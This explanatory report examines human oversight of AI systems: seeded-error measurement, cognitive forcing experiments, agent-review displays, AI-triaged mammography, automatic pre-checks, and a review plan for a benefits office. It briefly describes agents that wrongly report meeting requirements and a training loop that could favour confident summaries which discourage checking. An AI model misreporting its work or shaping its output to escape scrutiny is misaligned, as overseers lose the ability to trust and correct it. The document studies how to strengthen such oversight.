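An office that reviews AI recommendations can make realistic seeded errors more easily, because it can reuse mistakes the system has made. It also has to keep those errors from reaching the public, so if a caseworker approves a seeded refusal, the software must stop the letter from going out.

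### What measurement costs

Measuring how well human review works requires monitoring the reviewers, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could use the data for other purposes, such as performance evaluations. Staff may be more willing to accept errors planted to test them if poor results lead to a break or retraining rather than a smaller bonus.

The measures are also subject to Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop being useful once people work towards it. Staff given a minimum review time can leave files open while they do something else, and staff given a quota of overrides can reject good recommendations to meet it. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their projection scores, which gives them a reason to look for signs of a fake image, and they may miss a real knife as a result. A caseworker who notices that the seeded errors always involve payslips will check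 the payslips and skim the rest. The office needs to change the errors regularly and keep some measure that staff aren't working towards, such as re-examining randomly chosen approvals.

### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

The best-known experiment on making people think for themselves is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The researchers asked 199 people to cut a meal's carbohydrates by replacing one ingredient, using suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They tested three cognitive forcing designs. One made people answer before they saw the suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked.

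People with these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately saw a suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, though the second group may need the help more.

The heart-sound study, published five years later, found no such benefit for doctors. The study was small and could have missed a moderate benefit, and its task was harder than choosing ingredients, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But an employer can't assume that having experts record their own answers first will protect them from bad advice.

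If a caseworker assesses every claim before she sees the software's recommendation, the office saves little time by using the software. She could instead do this for a small random sample of claims, which would give her practice and show how often the software is wrong.

### Clearer displays and false confidence

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at Microsoft ran three studies, each with 12 people, on how to make an agent's work easier to check. They began with the standard display of Magentic-UI, which lists every step the browser agent takes, with summaries and screenshots. This display didn't help people much on harder tasks. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium question ended with a wrong answer, as did five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes.

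For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short account with links to screenshots, and a checklist of what a correct answer required, which came with a list of the agent's assumptions. People recognised 39 percent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 percent with the short account and 65 percent with the checklist. The questions differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, which suggests why a flowchart of that process might mislead them.

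The third study added the checklist, the assumptions and links to the full record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the standard one. Half the answers were wrong.

| Outcome | Standard display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to judge a wrong answer correctly | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
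| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which measure how much individual results vary, and corrects for small samples. When people found an error, the new display saved an average of 41 seconds. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference is 0.67 standard deviations. The correction reduces this to 0.65, and g is negative because people took less time with the new display. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Across all answers, the time saving was smaller (g = −0.29).

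The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new display didn't help them catch more errors. Its small advantage in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the standard display. The new display also made people more confident about the errors they missed.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed to this. They based the checklist on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green mark even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. A display that compared the agent's claims with independent evidence might do better, but they didn't test one.

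All of these estimates are uncertain. The interval for time includes zero, and the one for confidence only just excludes it. Participants could also use the web to do the task themselves, which may have evened out their accuracy. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life.

### Sending people to the riskiest cases

The strongest evidence for directing people's attention by risk comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. For half of the women, an AI system first rated the mammogram's risk, and that rating determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The system also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

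Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found and the workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. These results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening finds nothing, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

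| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With the AI, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers. They needed about 181 readings per cancer found, compared with 419 without it.

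The results for missed cancers are less clear. The trial met its main aim of showing that interval cancers would be at most 20 percent more common with AI, but it didn't show that they became rarer. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the AI group had 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

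The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. The other 65 may include cancers that the next screening would have caught and some that would never have caused harm. Finding a dangerous cancer a year or two earlier can matter a great deal, but these figures don't show that two radiologists would have missed all 76 until it was too late.

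MASAI also can't separate the effect of the risk ranking from that of the highlighting. And every mammogram still had a human reader, so the trial doesn't show that people can safely ignore the low-risk cases. Research on leaving those cases unread is less advanced. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study of past scans in which radiologists would have read only those the AI rated high-risk. This would have cut their reading by about 70 percent and missed 2.7 percent of the cancers that screening had found. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes a more cautious approach, which will be tested with nearly 700,000 women to see whether most images need only one specialist instead of two.

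A benefits office would find it harder to rank cases for review. The AI in the Swedish trial looked for cancer, which doctors can eventually confirm. The office needs to know where its own software is wrong, and AI systems vary widely in how well their confidence predicts their mistakes. The office could start with simple warning signs from past errors, such as a large one-off deposit, and check a random sample of the other cases for errors those signs miss.

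### Automatic checks before human review

Software is good at checks that need no judgement, such as whether the sums add up, whether a document is missing or whether an agent tried to use a file outside its folder, and fatigue doesn't affect it. People can then spend their time on questions such as whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment. Automatic checks can also involve judgement, as with the AI classifier that blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's permission study.

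However, a check can detect only the kinds of error it is designed to find, and it may make the same mistakes as the system. Suppose 50 of the office's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, 20 of them because the software mistook a one-off payment for monthly income. The office adds a checker that reads bank statements with the same software, so it misses all 20 of those errors but catches half of the other 30.

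That leaves 35 errors for the caseworkers. If they catch 60 percent of those, they miss 14, compared with 20 before the office bought the checker. But a green tick on every remaining file may make them less careful, and if they catch less than 43 percent, more errors get through than before.

Using a different AI model for the check may not be enough, because models can misread the same confusing document in the same way. Separate evidence is better, so the office could compare the software's income figure with the employer's payroll records, which don't depend on anyone's reading of a bank statement. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions. Before relying on a checker, the office can also test it on the system's past mistakes.

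AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Even a well-designed review may get worse over time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's warning about automation to AI agents. They argue that overseeing agents weakens the attention, critical thinking and task knowledge that oversight requires, because an overseer who mostly approves an agent's work gets little practice in any of them.

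They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may use it in training. A tired overseer approves whatever is fluent and easy to skim, so training could favour agents that write confident summaries and give people fewer reasons to check. People would then scrutinise the work even less, making their approvals even less reliable for training.

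This is a position paper without experiments, and the loop is a prediction. The claim about skills has better support, including the drop in doctors' detection of growths after AI came into use in colonoscopy. However, most of that evidence concerns people who use AI rather than review its work, and reviewing is also a form of practice. Programmers got better at fixing silent defects once they saw which ones they had missed. The decline that Mitchell and colleagues fear is most likely where overseers do no unaided work and never find out about their mistakes, as in many review jobs.

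They propose about twenty remedies and recommend combining several of them. Researchers have tested some of these, at least in related work:

| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Answer before seeing the AI's answer | Mixed |
| Plant known errors | A valid measure of airport screeners' performance, if there are enough images and they are hard enough |
| Check automatically before human review | Effective against dangerous commands in one company's test; weak against shared blind spots |
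| Train people to evaluate AI critically | Not enough on its own to protect doctors from bad advice |
| Take breaks | Restored attention in laboratory tasks; mammogram readers did well in long sessions |

Other remedies are supported mainly by reasoning or by evidence from other kinds of work. These include asking "what evidence would change your mind?" before a risky approval, rotating staff between assisted and unassisted work, and having a second AI watch for signs that the overseer is tiring. Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires. Nobody should rely on these remedies until someone has measured how they affect the errors people catch. Some are still worth trying because they cost little, such as making sure that the person who approves an agent's work doesn't benefit from approving it.

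Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as they happen. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The difference between agents and search engines is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Feedback would probably help them adapt, and most overseers get very little.

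Other critics expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but say that explanations can mislead and that tired reviewers need breaks or smaller caseloads, which no display can provide. The Microsoft results support the claim that explanations can mislead, since the improved display raised people's confidence without helping them catch more errors.

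The last objection is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete. The paper's reply is that nobody has demonstrated such alignment, and that developers who train AI on people's preferences depend on those people to notice what is wrong. If overseers' judgement declines, their ratings become less reliable. This is a good argument against relying on unchecked approvals, but a weaker one against training methods that test results directly, such as whether a calculation is correct.

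### A review plan for a benefits office

The plan below uses invented numbers. The office's software makes 1,000 recommendations a week, 200 to refuse a claim and 800 to pay. Two caseworkers with no phone duty each have 360 minutes a day for reviews, or 3,600 minutes a week between them. A proper review takes 9 minutes, and deciding a claim from scratch takes 18.

| What the caseworkers see each week | Number | Minutes each | Total minutes |
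|---|---|---|---|
| Every recommended refusal | 200 | 9 | 1,800 |
| Payments with a warning sign, such as a large one-off deposit | 80 | 9 | 720 |
| Other payments, chosen at random | 20 | 18 | 360 |
| Seeded errors | 20 | 9 | 180 |
| Cases known to be correct | 20 | 9 | 180 |
| Time kept free for difficult cases | | | 360 |

People review every refusal because a wrong one can leave someone without money for rent. They decide the 20 randomly chosen payments before seeing the software's answer. This keeps them in practice and shows how often the warning signs miss an error. The seeded errors and the cases known to be correct look like ordinary files, and both groups include refusals and payments.

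Suppose the software makes 50 errors a week, with 25 among the refusals, 15 among the flagged payments and 10 among the rest. If the caseworkers catch 80 percent of the errors they see, they catch about 32. If they reviewed the same number of real cases chosen at random, they would catch 12.

A legal commentary published by Mondaq points out that a reviewer who can reject an output but must clear several hundred by the end of the day has little practical authority. In this office, each file therefore shows the claimant's documents beside the recommendation. A caseworker can change the outcome, ask for more evidence or hold the case for a colleague, without a manager's permission or a written report. A caseworker must confirm every refusal before it goes out. If the reviewers fall behind, the letters are delayed and existing payments continue. The office doesn't count closed cases when it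 evaluates staff.

When a reviewer disagrees with the software, a senior caseworker uses the original documents to settle which decision was right and tells the reviewer. Reviewers also learn straight away whether they caught a seeded error. Once a month, someone who doesn't review individual files looks for patterns across all of them, such as a group of claimants that is refused more often than its circumstances explain.

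Every five weeks, the office adds up the results from 100 seeded errors. If the caseworkers caught fewer than 70, it stops using the software for refusals. If their true detection rate is 80 percent, there is less than a 1 percent chance that they will catch fewer than 70. If it has dropped to 60 percent, the chance is about 97 percent. The two caseworkers will have seen only about 50 seeded errors each, too few to judge either of them fairly, so the result applies only to the office as a whole.

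The refusals also stop if a refusal letter goes out without review, because that means the control itself has failed. Three confirmed errors with the same cause in a week also stop them, unless the office can identify every affected case and decide those by hand. The office restarts the software only after someone has fixed the cause and tested the system again with old errors. A new version from the supplier has to pass the same test before the office uses it.

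During a halt, staff would decide the 200 likely refusals from scratch. At 18 minutes each, that would take 3,600 minutes, which is all the time the two caseworkers have. They would have no time left to check the payments, so the office arranges in advance to borrow a third caseworker. Without one, a manager might be tempted to keep the software running after a bad result.
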